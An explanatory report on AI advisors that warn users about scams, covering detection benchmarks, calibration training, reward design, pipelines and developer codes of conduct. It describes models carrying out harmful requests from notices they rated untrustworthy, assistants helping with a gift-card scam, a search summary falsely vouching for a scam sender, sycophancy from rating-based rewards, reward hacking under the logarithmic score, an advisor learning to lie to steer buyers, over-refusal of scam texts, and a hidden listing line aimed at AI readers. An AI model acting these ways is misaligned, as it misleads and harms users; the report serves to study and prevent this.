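Some recent systems catch nearly every scam in a test, but their false-alarm rates depend heavily on which innocent messages the test includes. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) tested a detector that uses several language-model components to follow a chat as it develops. It caught 126 of 128 scam conversations (98.4%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 innocent ones (2.7%).

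Most of the innocent conversations were everyday chats from public research collections and looked nothing like scams. For a harder test, the researchers wrote 76 innocent conversations that open the way scams do, such as a real fraud alert from a bank or a relative asking for help. The detector wrongly flagged 5 of these (6.6%).

According to the paper, the four false alarms (2.7%) came from innocent conversations that the researchers had written to resemble scams. Only 15 of the 150 innocent conversations were of this kind, so the detector was apparently wrong about 4 of those 15 (27%) and none of the other 135. The table shows how much this difference matters to someone who receives a flag.

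| Innocent conversations | False alarms | Flags that are right if 1 in 10 chats is a scam | If 1 in 100 is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full set of 150 | 2.7% | 80% | 27% |
| The 76 scam-like ones | 6.6% | 62% | 13% |
| The 15 scam-like ones among the 150 | 27% | 29% | 4% |

These samples are small, so the true rate for the 76 conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8% to 14.5%. The detector flagged none of the 10 innocent marketplace chats, the closest match to the laptop sale, but by the same formula the true rate for such chats could be as high as 28%.

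People also find innocent messages hard to recognise. Adnan and colleagues showed 12 conversations to 100 people who had no help from the detector. The participants correctly identified 73.5% of the scams but only 49.5% of the innocent conversations. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because "not sure" counted as wrong and made up about a fifth of their answers.

### Why an innocent message that looks like a scam is the hard case

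Scammers copy honest messages, so a bank's fraud alert and a good fake may have identical wording. Evidence that is equally common in scams and honest messages shouldn't change the odds that a message is a scam. The two alerts differ in whether the phone number in the message belongs to the bank, which the text alone doesn't show.

One part of Adnan and colleagues' detector looks up such facts. When the researchers removed it, the detector caught just as many scams, but its false alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 6.7%. This is some evidence that independent checks help an AI advisor for the same reason they help a person. But the choice of prompt may matter as much. Two simpler versions, in which the same language model read the whole conversation at once, wrongly flagged 1.3% and 6.7% of the innocent chats.

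A test can't measure this problem if all its innocent messages are easy to recognize. Lu, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 175,430 scam exchanges that people posted on Reddit and asked four models whether each looked like a scam. Their innocent messages were chats about everyday topics. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, missed 6.9% and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the innocent chats. But a model could get a similarly low rate by treating every message about money or a job as a scam, so the 0.5% is weak evidence of how often Llama would flag an honest recruiter.

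A version of the Mistral model specially trained to detect fraud wrongly flagged 60.2% of the innocent chats, so specialised training doesn't guarantee better judgment. All four models did worst on wrong-number scams, which open with a friendly message that seems meant for someone else and often contains nothing suspicious. GPT-5's service also refused to assess about 4% of the scams because of "inappropriate content" such as swearing, so scammers could easily avoid a verdict by including such content.

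### A rental scam, one message at a time

People need a warning before they send money, so it matters how early a model reacts. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams and 60 honest. Five models read each conversation in up to five stages. At each stage, the model had to choose "continue", "verify", "warn" or "stop" and name anything that was wrong. The honest landlords also asked for fees and documents or delayed viewings, so some honest conversations were hard to tell from scams.

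| Model | Intervened in scams | Intervened in honest rentals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, by far the newest of the five models, did very well. Whenever it intervened in a scam, it did so before the scammer made the dangerous request. Llama intervened more often with honest landlords than with scammers, so its warnings were, if anything, weak evidence that the landlord was honest.

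Advice to "verify" counts as an intervention in these rates, just as "stop" does. Some of the false alarms are therefore less serious than they look, because advising a renter to make an easy check can be right even when the landlord turns out to be honest.

An advisor that recommends a check also needs to identify what to check. In 60 of the scams, the contact might be a real person with a real job but had no control over the property on offer. Claude intervened in 51 of these, but its first intervention correctly named the problem in only 16. A renter who responded by confirming that the contact worked for a letting agency could feel reassured and still lose the deposit.

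The scammers' messages were fixed in advance, so none of them changed tactics when a model became suspicious. Real scammers would.

### When nobody mentions a scam

People who don't suspect a scam ask how to pay rather than whether the deal is a scam. Squire's *AI can answer almost anything. But can it spot a scam?* describes a test of ChatGPT and Gemini by the security company F-Secure. The test used 35 scenarios, each in four versions with progressively more warning signs. The first version of one scenario was "How do I use a Bitcoin ATM?" In the last, the user was trying to pay a tax bill that they had just learned about from a text message. A third model, Claude, scored the 840 answers for how clearly they warned the user.

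The assistants flagged about 95% of the fully described scams without being asked, but they also warned in response to about a fifth of the harmless questions. A warning therefore multiplies the odds of a scam by only about five. If one such question in ten came from a real victim, about a third of the warnings would be right. Squire considers the extra warnings mostly a benefit. That is reasonable when the warning is a single sentence, but less so if regular users learn to skip it.

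The assistants also failed completely in some cases, which the average doesn't show. One user wanted a quicker way to scratch the silver coating off 20 gift cards to read the codes to "this guy over the phone", which is a classic scam. Both assistants offered scratching tips every time. In a scenario about a work-from-home job reshipping parcels, ChatGPT gave a strong warning in two of three identical runs and no warning in the third. A user who asked once could easily have got the third answer and taken the lack of a warning as reassurance.

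### Choosing the action

An advisor can recognise a problem and still recommend the wrong thing. When GPT-4.1 mini read Xu and colleagues' finished conversations in one go, it correctly named the problem in 31 of the 60 cases where the contact lacked the authority they claimed, but chose "continue" in all 31. GPT-4o also named the problem correctly but chose "continue" in 38 of the 60 cases where there was too little evidence to trust the contact. However, GPT-4o named a problem in all 60 honest rentals too, so its correct answers are weak evidence that it had detected a problem.

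RiskEval, the January 2026 test by Wang and colleagues, measures this step more precisely. It told ten models that a correct answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose λ points, and declining to answer would score zero. By the same reasoning as the earlier action threshold, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least

λ / (1 + λ).

That is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

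The laptop sale falls at the top of this range. Skipping the earlier £5 check saves the buyer £5 if the seller is honest and costs an extra £715 on average if the sale is a scam. The extra loss is 143 times the saving, a penalty of 143, so the advisor should say "just pay" only if it is at least 99.3% confident that the seller is honest.

In the experiment, the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

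Wang and colleagues then applied the rule to each model's stated confidence themselves, instead of leaving the decision to the model. The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard expert questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each score is the average points per question divided by 1 + λ, so that scores under different penalties can be compared.

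| Questions and penalties | GPT-5-mini decides | Rule applied outside the model | Never answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Humanity's Last Exam*, penalties of 10 or more | −0.537 | −0.087 | 0 |
| *Humanity's Last Exam*, all penalties | −0.241 | −0.080 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond, all penalties | 0.252 | 0.320 | 0 |

With penalties of 10 or more, the rule cut GPT-5-mini's average loss on *Humanity's Last Exam* by 84%, but never answering would have done better still, as it would have for all ten models on that exam. The rule relies on the model's confidence figures, and GPT-5-mini's differed from its actual accuracy by about 58 percentage points on average. On GPQA Diamond, the gap was only about 9 points, and the rule beat both the model's own choices and never answering.

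This supports doing the arithmetic in ordinary software, as long as the developer has first checked the model's probabilities against real outcomes. If a third of the sales that the model rates 99.5% safe are actually unsafe, the software will still advise buyers to pay.

RiskEval used exam questions, and declining to answer one is quite different from telling a buyer to check a seller. Developers train models to attempt exam questions but to be careful about money, so a model that never declines a physics question might readily recommend caution about a bank transfer.

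### Results on other and newer models

Some models respond to the stakes, but not by the right amount. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several tests of this. In one, leading models declined more questions as the penalty for wrong answers grew, but still fell short of the best policy. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value. In another, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even though the confidence threshold for answering was only 10%. Telling models to decline when unsure also had more effect than the size of the penalty. A developer could therefore make an advisor more cautious by mentioning caution in the prompt, but the advisor might then be equally cautious about a £20 textbook and a £20,000 house deposit.

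External filters still help with more recent models. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested filters that replace doubtful answers with "I don't know". GPT-5.5 answered 41% of short factual questions wrongly without a filter and about 30% with one. In one version, the filter withheld 15% of the answers, about three-quarters of which were wrong. About a third of the remaining answers were still wrong.

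Before a payment, the best choice is often to find out more, and models differ in how readily they do so. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) let models look at safety evidence before making a decision. Claude Opus 4.8 looked 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 69% and o3, an older OpenAI model, 48%. Looking at this evidence is a little like checking a seller's record of complaints before advising someone on a payment.

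Cancer care is a closer parallel to "check first", because the right decision is often to ask for another test. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), about 84% of the questions called for more information before treatment. Some models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but chose something else in their final decision. This happened on 3.1% of questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 7% to 9% with the more cautious open models. Gemini's lower rate doesn't reflect better judgment, since it committed to a decision more readily, often the wrong one. Gemini and GPT-5.5 made serious errors three to five times as often as the other seven models.

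### Acting on messages they rate as suspicious

The gap can be much larger when the user asks the model to do something. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices, such as demands for payment or fake schedule changes. Each model first rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked the model to follow the notice, using simulated tools for tasks such as sending money and submitting forms.

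Even when the models had rated a notice 3 or lower, they still carried out between 27% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and 99% (Qwen3-14B, a small open model) of the harmful requests. Making the notices look more like scams lowered the models' ratings by about a point, but lowered the share of harmful requests they carried out by only about 5 percentage points.

Gemini did better on payments than its 27% indicates, refusing every false request for money or login details. Its failures all involved practical matters such as times and places, where it followed 48% of the false notices despite rating their credibility at 1.7 on average. It seems to have reacted more to the type of request than to its own rating. That works for a demand to pay a fine in gift cards, but it could miss a scam that looks like an ordinary purchase, such as an £800 transfer for a laptop.

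Asking for the rating first made the models safer. When Kanaan and colleagues left that question out, the share of harmful requests that the models carried out rose by 15 percentage points on average, and by 27 points for requests involving payments and login details. An advisor may therefore do better if it estimates the risk before responding to a request like "help me pay this seller".

A general warning about misleading messages also reduced harm, cutting the share of false notices that Gemini acted on from 29% to 7%. But it lowered the share of legitimate requests that Gemini completed from 89% to 48%. If one notice in ten were false, the warning would prevent 22 harmful actions per 1,000 requests and stop 369 legitimate requests, or about 17 for each harmful action prevented.

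The other four models in the experiment were small and open, and the researchers didn't distinguish between models that acted silently and models that warned the user while acting. A chatbot that only gives advice also leaves the user a chance to stop, unlike an assistant with access to the user's bank account.

### When the user wants to hear that it's safe

A buyer who already has strong hopes of getting the laptop may ask, "It's fine to pay by transfer, isn't it?" AI models have a known tendency to agree with their users, called sycophancy, so this buyer may get a more reassuring answer than a buyer who sounds doubtful would.

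The nearest evidence comes from Kanaan and colleagues, who compared asking models directly to act on a notice with asking them to handle it appropriately. The models acted on 67% of the notices they distrusted when asked directly, and on 27% when given the vaguer request. But the vaguer wording also reduced the number of legitimate requests they completed by a similar proportion, so it affected their general willingness to act more than their judgment. Squire similarly found that asking "Could this be a scam?" reliably made the assistants more protective, but the people who most need a warning are the least likely to add that question.

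Neither experiment varied what the user hoped to hear. A direct test would describe the same sale twice, once from a neutral buyer and once from a buyer who badly wants the laptop and has promised the seller the money. The estimated risk should be the same both times, because the buyer's hopes are not evidence about the seller. The recommendation could reasonably differ a little, since the eager buyer may lose more by backing out. If researchers compared only the final advice, they might count a sensible adjustment as flattery.

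### Putting the risk into words

Even a correct estimate can mislead if the model describes it in the wrong words. In their July 2026 study of nine models, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested this choice of words on its own. They gave each model 100 probability estimates, each for an event such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. For each one, the model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

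The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1, mainly on whether they used stronger words for higher numbers. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, compared with 0.78 for the next best model, and it used words with roughly the meanings experts give them. On uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no model exceeded 0.40. Giving the models the correct summary figures did not help, so the problem was probably word choice, not arithmetic.

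The test's design partly explains the low uncertainty scores. Even the least certain prediction in the test had a plausible range of only about 14 percentage points either side of the estimate, so a model that never chose "completely uncertain" may have been right. When the researchers scored the models by the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Still, the models mostly used the same few middling phrases however wide the range was. Such a model might describe "4 to 15 in 100" and "7.5 to 8.5 in 100" to the laptop buyer in the same way.

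Models and people also attach different numbers to the same words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the probabilities that 19 models gave for 11 words and phrases with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the words in the right order but gave most of them higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which meant about 51% to the models and 37% to people. The models also rated "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people did.

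If a model calls a 51% risk of a scam "possible", a typical reader may think the risk is 37%, which is a dangerous underestimate. Readers can also overestimate risk, as Budescu's volunteers did when they took "very unlikely" to mean a much higher risk than it officially does.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied 115 such expressions and also found that models use "possible" to express more confidence than people do. They then tested whether the usual human meanings of a model's words could predict which of its answers were right. The predictions were better than chance in seven of eight cases, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on one set of maths problems. Predictions improved when they based each word's value on how often the model's answers were right when it used that word.

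A bank could do the same with its own advisor. If 6% of the sales that the advisor calls "probably safe" turn out to be scams, the bank knows what the phrase means in practice, but the customer doesn't. It would be safer for the bank's software to insert "about 6 in 100" and let the model write the rest of the message.

### A wrong reassurance

In *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* (O'Shea, 2025), an investigative writer at the New Zealand group Consumer NZ describes a failure from a user's point of view. O'Shea's partner received an email warning that malicious software called FluBot had infected their Android phone. O'Shea searched for the sender's address on Google to look for reports from other victims. Google's AI Overviews, which puts an AI-written summary above the search results, called it "a legitimate sender address for security alerts from Google related to Android devices"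 and advised taking appropriate action.

The email was a scam. Google's press office quickly confirmed to O'Shea that the address had nothing to do with the company, but most people can't check with the press office. Google later told O'Shea that the vast majority of AI Overviews are helpful and factual, and that it uses errors to improve its systems.

The system failed at all three steps. It misjudged the address, recommended acting on the email and expressed no doubt in the answer itself. The only caution was small print at the bottom saying that AI responses may include mistakes. It appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it gave O'Shea no reason to doubt this one.

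O'Shea was also using the search as an independent check, but the AI summary made it a reason to trust the scammer. The AI would have done better to state that it couldn't confirm who owned the address. It could then have advised O'Shea to install nothing from the email and to look for the alert in the phone's own security settings, where an email sender can't plant one.

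## How to train an AI advisor for this work

Developers shape much of an advisor's behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, each scored by a formula called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. An advisor therefore picks up whatever habits score well, including ones the developer didn't want.

Suppose a developer subtracts one point for every pound that users pay to scammers and counts nothing else. The table applies this reward to the £800 laptop at a risk of 8%, assuming the buyer follows the advice. The last column also subtracts the £5 cost of the check and the £150 that a buyer loses by giving up an honest sale.

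| Advice | Points if it is a scam | Points if the seller is honest | Average, scam losses only | Average, all costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | −800 | 0 | −64 | −64 |
| Check first | −80 | 0 | −6.40 | −11.40 |
| Don't pay | 0 | 0 | 0 | −138 |

If the reward includes only scam losses, "Don't pay" scores best at any risk above zero, even for a rent payment with a one in a million chance of fraud, so the advisor learns to warn about everything. When the reward includes all losses, "Don't pay" scores worst and "Check first" scores best.

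User ratings cause the opposite problem. Suppose 100 buyers who want to pay each face an 8% risk of a scam. If the advisor tells them all to go ahead and they rate it after the sale, 92 are pleased. If it tells them to check first, perhaps a quarter of the 92 with honest sellers resent the trouble. About 76 buyers are then pleased, including the seven or so whom the check saved from a scam. Reassurance gets better ratings, although it costs buyers an average of £64 instead of £11.40. Its ratings are even better if buyers give them at the end of the chat, before anyone has lost money.

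In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check.

### Innocent cases that look like scams

An advisor can't learn how harmful false alarms are from training data that contains only scams. Kim and colleagues, who tested predictions of a scam caller's next words, trained small models on 22,712 examples. Half came from real Korean scam calls in which the caller posed as a prosecutor. The other half showed a real police officer summoning someone, an honest call that closely resembles the scam.

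The paper gives errors as shares of all test cases. Half of those cases were innocent, so the table doubles the figures to give error rates.

| Model | Scams missed | Innocent calls flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 38% | 2% |
| EEVE-Korean 10.8B, before training | 18% | 42% |
| EEVE-Korean 10.8B, after training | 2% | 2% |
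| GPT-4o, no special training | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no special training | 0% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, no special training | 0% | 66% |

A test of only scams would have given full marks to the three commercial models, all now old, and to the untrained Llama, which called everything a scam. Training fixed EEVE-Korean but made Llama too likely to judge scams innocent. The innocent examples came from a different source than the real scam calls, so the models may have partly learned to tell the sources apart.

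The developer also has to correct the model's scores if the training data contains equal numbers of scams and legitimate cases, as with the matched pairs in the dataset by Ghafariasl and colleagues. Where only one case in ten is a scam, a case that such a model scores at 90% has a 50% chance of being one.

### Scoring the stated probability

A developer can train an advisor to state honest probabilities by rewarding it with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score for stating the true probability. The best-known rule is the Brier score, which penalizes a stated probability *q* by (*q* − 1)² when the event happens and *q*² when it doesn't. If the true risk is 8%, the average penalty is 0.074 for saying 8%, 0.080 for saying 0%, and 0.25 for saying 50%.

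Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built this into the training of models that reason before they answer. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Their method, RLCR, has the model state its confidence *q* as well, and subtracts the Brier penalty:

reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²,

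where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Says it is 100% sure | Says 50% | Says 0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |

A model gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. Suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states *p* as its confidence. The average Brier penalty is then *p*(1 − *p*), so the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², which rises with *p*. Giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence avoids the penalty, but the reward is also zero.

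The proof depends on the penalty having an upper limit. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty for confident mistakes has no limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model could then avoid the penalty by deliberately giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. With the logarithmic score in the formula above, this strategy scores higher on average than an honest attempt whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

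Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information needed to answer. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

| Model | Right answers, familiar task | Calibration error, familiar task | Right answers, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
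| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with RLCR almost eliminated the error on the familiar task with little loss of accuracy. Prompting the normally trained model to analyse its own uncertainty, without changing the reward, had a far smaller effect, reducing the error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

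The results on new tasks are worse. A typical gap of 21 percentage points is far too large for the laptop sale, where the choice between paying and checking depends on whether the risk is above 0.7%. A developer can't expect an advisor trained on trivia to give good probabilities about sellers. The developer needs to train it on scams and honest sales, and retrain it as scammers change their methods.

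The Brier score also has a weakness when risks are small. Saying 0.5% when the truth is 8% adds about as much to the penalty as saying 50% when the truth is 58%. For the laptop buyer, the first mistake changes the advice from "check" to "pay" and costs £53 on average, while the second doesn't change the advice. The logarithmic score penalises the first mistake about 12 times as heavily as the second. It is also safe here if the advisor always has to state the probability that the sale is a scam, because then the advisor can't score well by choosing an answer it knows is wrong and giving it a low probability. The developer should still forbid extreme probabilities, since a single mislabelled case could outweigh hundreds of correct ones.

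### Scoring what the reader comes to believe

An AI advisor can estimate a probability correctly and still describe it in a misleading way. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a training method that scores the reader's forecast instead of the model's. The model writes a passage that includes statements of confidence, and a second language model, acting as the reader, uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The more probability the reader assigns to the true answer, the higher the first model's reward. Before this stage, the model is trained on examples of text with confidence statements, which gives it a starting point to improve on. In tests with simulated and human readers, the trained model's text led to better-calibrated forecasts than text from models trained only to be factual, with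 similar accuracy.

For the laptop, this reward would discourage "very unlikely to be a scam" if readers take it to mean 33%, as Budescu's volunteers did. But it works only if the simulated reader misunderstands words the way people do. Models take "possible" to mean a higher probability than people do, so an advisor trained with a model as its reader could learn to call a 51% risk "possible" and be rewarded for it. Developers should fit the simulated reader to data on how people interpret these words, or have the advisor write "8 in 100", which leaves less room for misunderstanding.

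### A simulated buyer

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) takes a similar approach, but its simulated listener decides whether to accept each answer. As Damani and colleagues describe it, the speaker's reward depends on how confident the listener thinks the speaker is. The speaker does well when the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. When real people were the listeners, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the model than before training, and about as many right ones.

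A developer could extend this to scams by simulating a buyer who has £800, wants the laptop and can pay, check or walk away. The advisor's reward would depend on the buyer's final result, including any time or money spent checking and any bargains missed. Some simulated buyers should be stubborn, some easily frightened, and some coached by a fraudster.

The advisor could learn to manipulate buyers. Suppose a stubborn buyer makes the check 30% of the time when told the true risk of 8%, and 80% of the time when falsely told that it is 90%, and otherwise pays without checking. Telling the truth then costs the buyer £48 on average and lying costs £22, so a reward that counts only money would teach the advisor to lie.

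Adding a Brier penalty for the buyer's false belief reduces exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it, because the penalty grows with the square of the distortion and is tiny for small distortions. If the buyer's willingness to check rises steadily between those two points, and the developer multiplies the Brier penalty by £100, the advisor does best by saying 24%. The multiplier has to be about £1,600 to bring the advisor within one percentage point of the truth. It would be simpler not to let the advisor choose the number it reports.

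### Putting the costs in the task

None of these methods teaches an advisor that 8% calls for different advice on a textbook and a house deposit. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most tests encourage guessing because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. They propose stating the penalty in the question. The scoring is the same as in RiskEval, but the test also tells the model how confident it must be to answer. If that threshold is *t*, a mistake loses

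*t* / (1 − *t*)

points. For a threshold of 90%, a mistake therefore loses nine points.

The proposal is mainly about how developers grade models, but they could also use it to train them. Since the models in RiskEval mostly ignored the penalties they were given, Wang and colleagues suggest training that directly penalises models for failing to respond to risk. A developer could show the advisor the same evidence of an 8% risk three times, changing what is at stake each time. According to the earlier cost tables, the right advice is to pay for the £20 textbook, check the laptop seller and stop the house deposit. An advisor that is always cautious would get the textbook wrong and one that is always relaxed would get the deposit wrong, so only an advisor that uses the costs can score well on all three.

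Real outcomes are hard to train on because a buyer who walks away rarely learns whether the seller was honest. In a simulated sale, the developer knows whether the seller is honest, so the developer will probably have to use simulated sales to teach the advisor to take costs into account, and real sales to correct the probabilities.

### One model or a pipeline

A developer can apply all this training to a single model that reads the conversation, judges the risk, chooses the action and writes the reply. The alternative is a pipeline that gives each job to a separate part:

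1. A language model extracts the facts, such as the price, the payment method and whether the buyer has seen the laptop.
2. A scorer, which the developer has calibrated on past cases, turns the facts into a probability of 8%.
3. Ordinary software works out the average cost of paying, checking and walking away, and picks the check.
4. The language model explains the result, without being able to change the number or the recommendation.

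The evidence for the pipeline is encouraging but indirect, because neither of the two relevant experiments involved scams or people who needed advice. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on very hard exam questions, and applying the cost rule outside the model improved the results of all ten. Damani and colleagues tried using a separate model only to judge whether the main model's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on the familiar task and 0.24 on new ones, slightly worse than RLCR's 0.03 and 0.21, and this approach required running two large models.

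The pipeline's main advantage is that outsiders can audit it. If a buyer complains, the bank can look up the facts, the score and the costs behind the advice and see which was wrong. An auditor can compare a year of scores with reported scams, or notice that the bank has set the cost of a lost bargain at zero. When refund law changes, the bank can update one figure instead of retraining a model.

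With a single model, an auditor has to infer how much weight it gives each kind of mistake from its behaviour, for example by changing the price in otherwise identical conversations until the advice changes. Asking the model for its reasons is no substitute, since the explanation it gives may have played no part in the decision. Someone also has to review the last step of a pipeline, because a language model that must recommend a check can still weaken that advice by praising the seller.

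### When the buyer adds a fact

The single model is better at using facts that nobody planned for. For example, if the buyer mentions that a friend bought a laptop from the same seller last month, a scorer with no input for this fact would still return 8%, and the buyer would rightly wonder whether the advisor had considered it.

One remedy is for the language model to estimate how much more common the new fact is among honest sellers than among fraudsters, and for the software to update the odds. If a satisfied friend is five times as common among honest sellers, the risk falls from 8% to 1.7%. That is still above 0.7%, so the £5 check remains the best choice. The estimate of five is a guess, but the pipeline records it, so an auditor can question it. In a single model, the same guess would affect the answer without being recorded.

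The update wrongly counts a fact twice if the scorer has already used it, for instance through the friend's own payment to that account. The fact may also be false, because a fraudster can tell the buyer to say that the two of them have met, just as some sellers probably coached Santander's customers. A pipeline can limit how far unverified statements lower the risk. If such statements can cut the odds by a factor of ten at most, an 8% risk can't fall below 0.86%, and the advisor will still recommend the check whatever the buyer says. A single model has no such limit unless training happens to produce one.

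Sometimes a new fact changes the options more than the risk. If the seller is 300 miles away and has already posted the laptop, the buyer can no longer spend £5 to go and view it. The pipeline would still recommend viewing it unless the language model can make the software remove that option and look for another, such as the platform's secure payment.

A bank should use the pipeline because it has payment records and has to answer for its decisions. A general chatbot has less data to give a scorer, so it will rely on the language model for most of the judgment. It can still use software for the arithmetic and estimate the risk before drafting a reply, a step that made models safer in the experiment by Kanaan and colleagues.

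### What the developers' own rules require

The large developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these affect training too.

Sibarium (2026) reports in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* that Anthropic announced an 84-page constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, meant to instil "good judgment" in place of a fixed list of rules. Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives while caring about their long-term wellbeing. When a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy. Anthropic also wants Claude to express no more or less confidence than it has, and to avoid needless warnings and lectures. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not turn it against the users it is talking to.

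OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which dates from 2024. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a document that combines background values with explicit rules and is still evolving, so details may change. Under the February 2025 version, models should help users make their own best decisions. They should mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and take more care when a mistake could do serious harm. The facts in their answers should not depend on how the user phrases the question. OpenAI also ranks the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

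Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is the newest of the three and is mostly about human control over AI. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and should guide the development of the company's models from 2027. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the code ranks first, the deploying business's policies second and the user's preferences third. A model must accept correction and shutdown, and must fail at a task if succeeding would seriously violate the code. Text from websites, files and other AI systems has no authority over the model by default. The draft covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not the others it hosts, and Microsoft isn't yet using it in training.

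### The £800 sale under these rules

These documents rule out some bad advice. A Claude or ChatGPT advisor would break its developer's rules if it called the laptop sale safe just because the buyer hoped to hear that. An MAI model would break Microsoft's rules if it obeyed a line hidden in the listing that told AI systems to describe the seller as verified. A bank can't have Claude exaggerate the risk to avoid paying refunds, because that would be using Claude against the bank's own customers.

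OpenAI's ranking and "good judgment" don't settle how cautious an advisor should be. The ranking puts results in order but doesn't specify how much worse one is than another, and a threshold depends on those differences. The best advice may change if a confident wrong answer is 100 times as bad as a hedged one instead of twice as bad. "Good judgment" also doesn't determine how many honest sellers a buyer should turn down to avoid one fraudster.

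Respect for autonomy is also ambiguous here because the advisor can't tell whether the buyer is being deceived. Helping a deceived buyer with the transfer would serve the fraudster's plan instead of the buyer's. But at a risk of 8%, about 92 of every 100 such buyers are not being deceived, and refusing to help them would be the paternalism that Anthropic wants Claude to avoid.

Under Microsoft's ranking, a bank's policy of discouraging every transfer to a new payee would outrank the wishes of a buyer who has heard the risk and wants to pay. Hennis notes that the ranking doesn't change anyone's legal or contractual duties, but a bank could follow such a policy without breaking the law. The rule about outside text doesn't help much with scams either, because a deceived buyer repeats the seller's claims in their own words, so the model receives those claims as the user's.

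A developer therefore has to add rules for such cases and train on them. For a private sale of £800 at a risk of about 8%, a workable rule would have the advisor state the risk, recommend one check that the seller can't fake, and explain when paying without it would be reasonable. If the buyer declines the check, the advisor should ask once whether anyone is telling them what to say or urging them to hurry. If the answer is no, it should help with the payment and suggest the safest method available. Graders could score replies against each part of the rule, and a customer or regulator who thought it too strict or too lax could point to the part they would change.

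## How to test whether the advice helped and left people free to choose

Testers can learn whether an advisor helps only by following what people do with its advice. If a chatbot correctly warns the laptop buyer about a scam and the buyer pays anyway, a test of detection counts this as a success, although the buyer has lost £800. The same test does not count the loss to a buyer who gives up a good deal after a false warning about an honest seller.

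NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, which summarises research on AI security advice, proposes a better question: "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" Even correct advice can turn out badly. For example, telling a worried customer to check the balance in their banking app is sensible, unless a scammer is watching through screen sharing.

Few studies of scam detectors test whether the advice helped people and left them free to choose. Adnan and colleagues let people use their detector but treated the results as exploratory feedback. Kim and colleagues measured how suspicious their listeners became but didn't measure whether they would have sent money.

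### What to count

Testers should measure how much money the advice saved, how many honest payments people still completed and how much time everyone spent. They should compare these results with those of a group that got no advice, because some people would have spotted the scam anyway.

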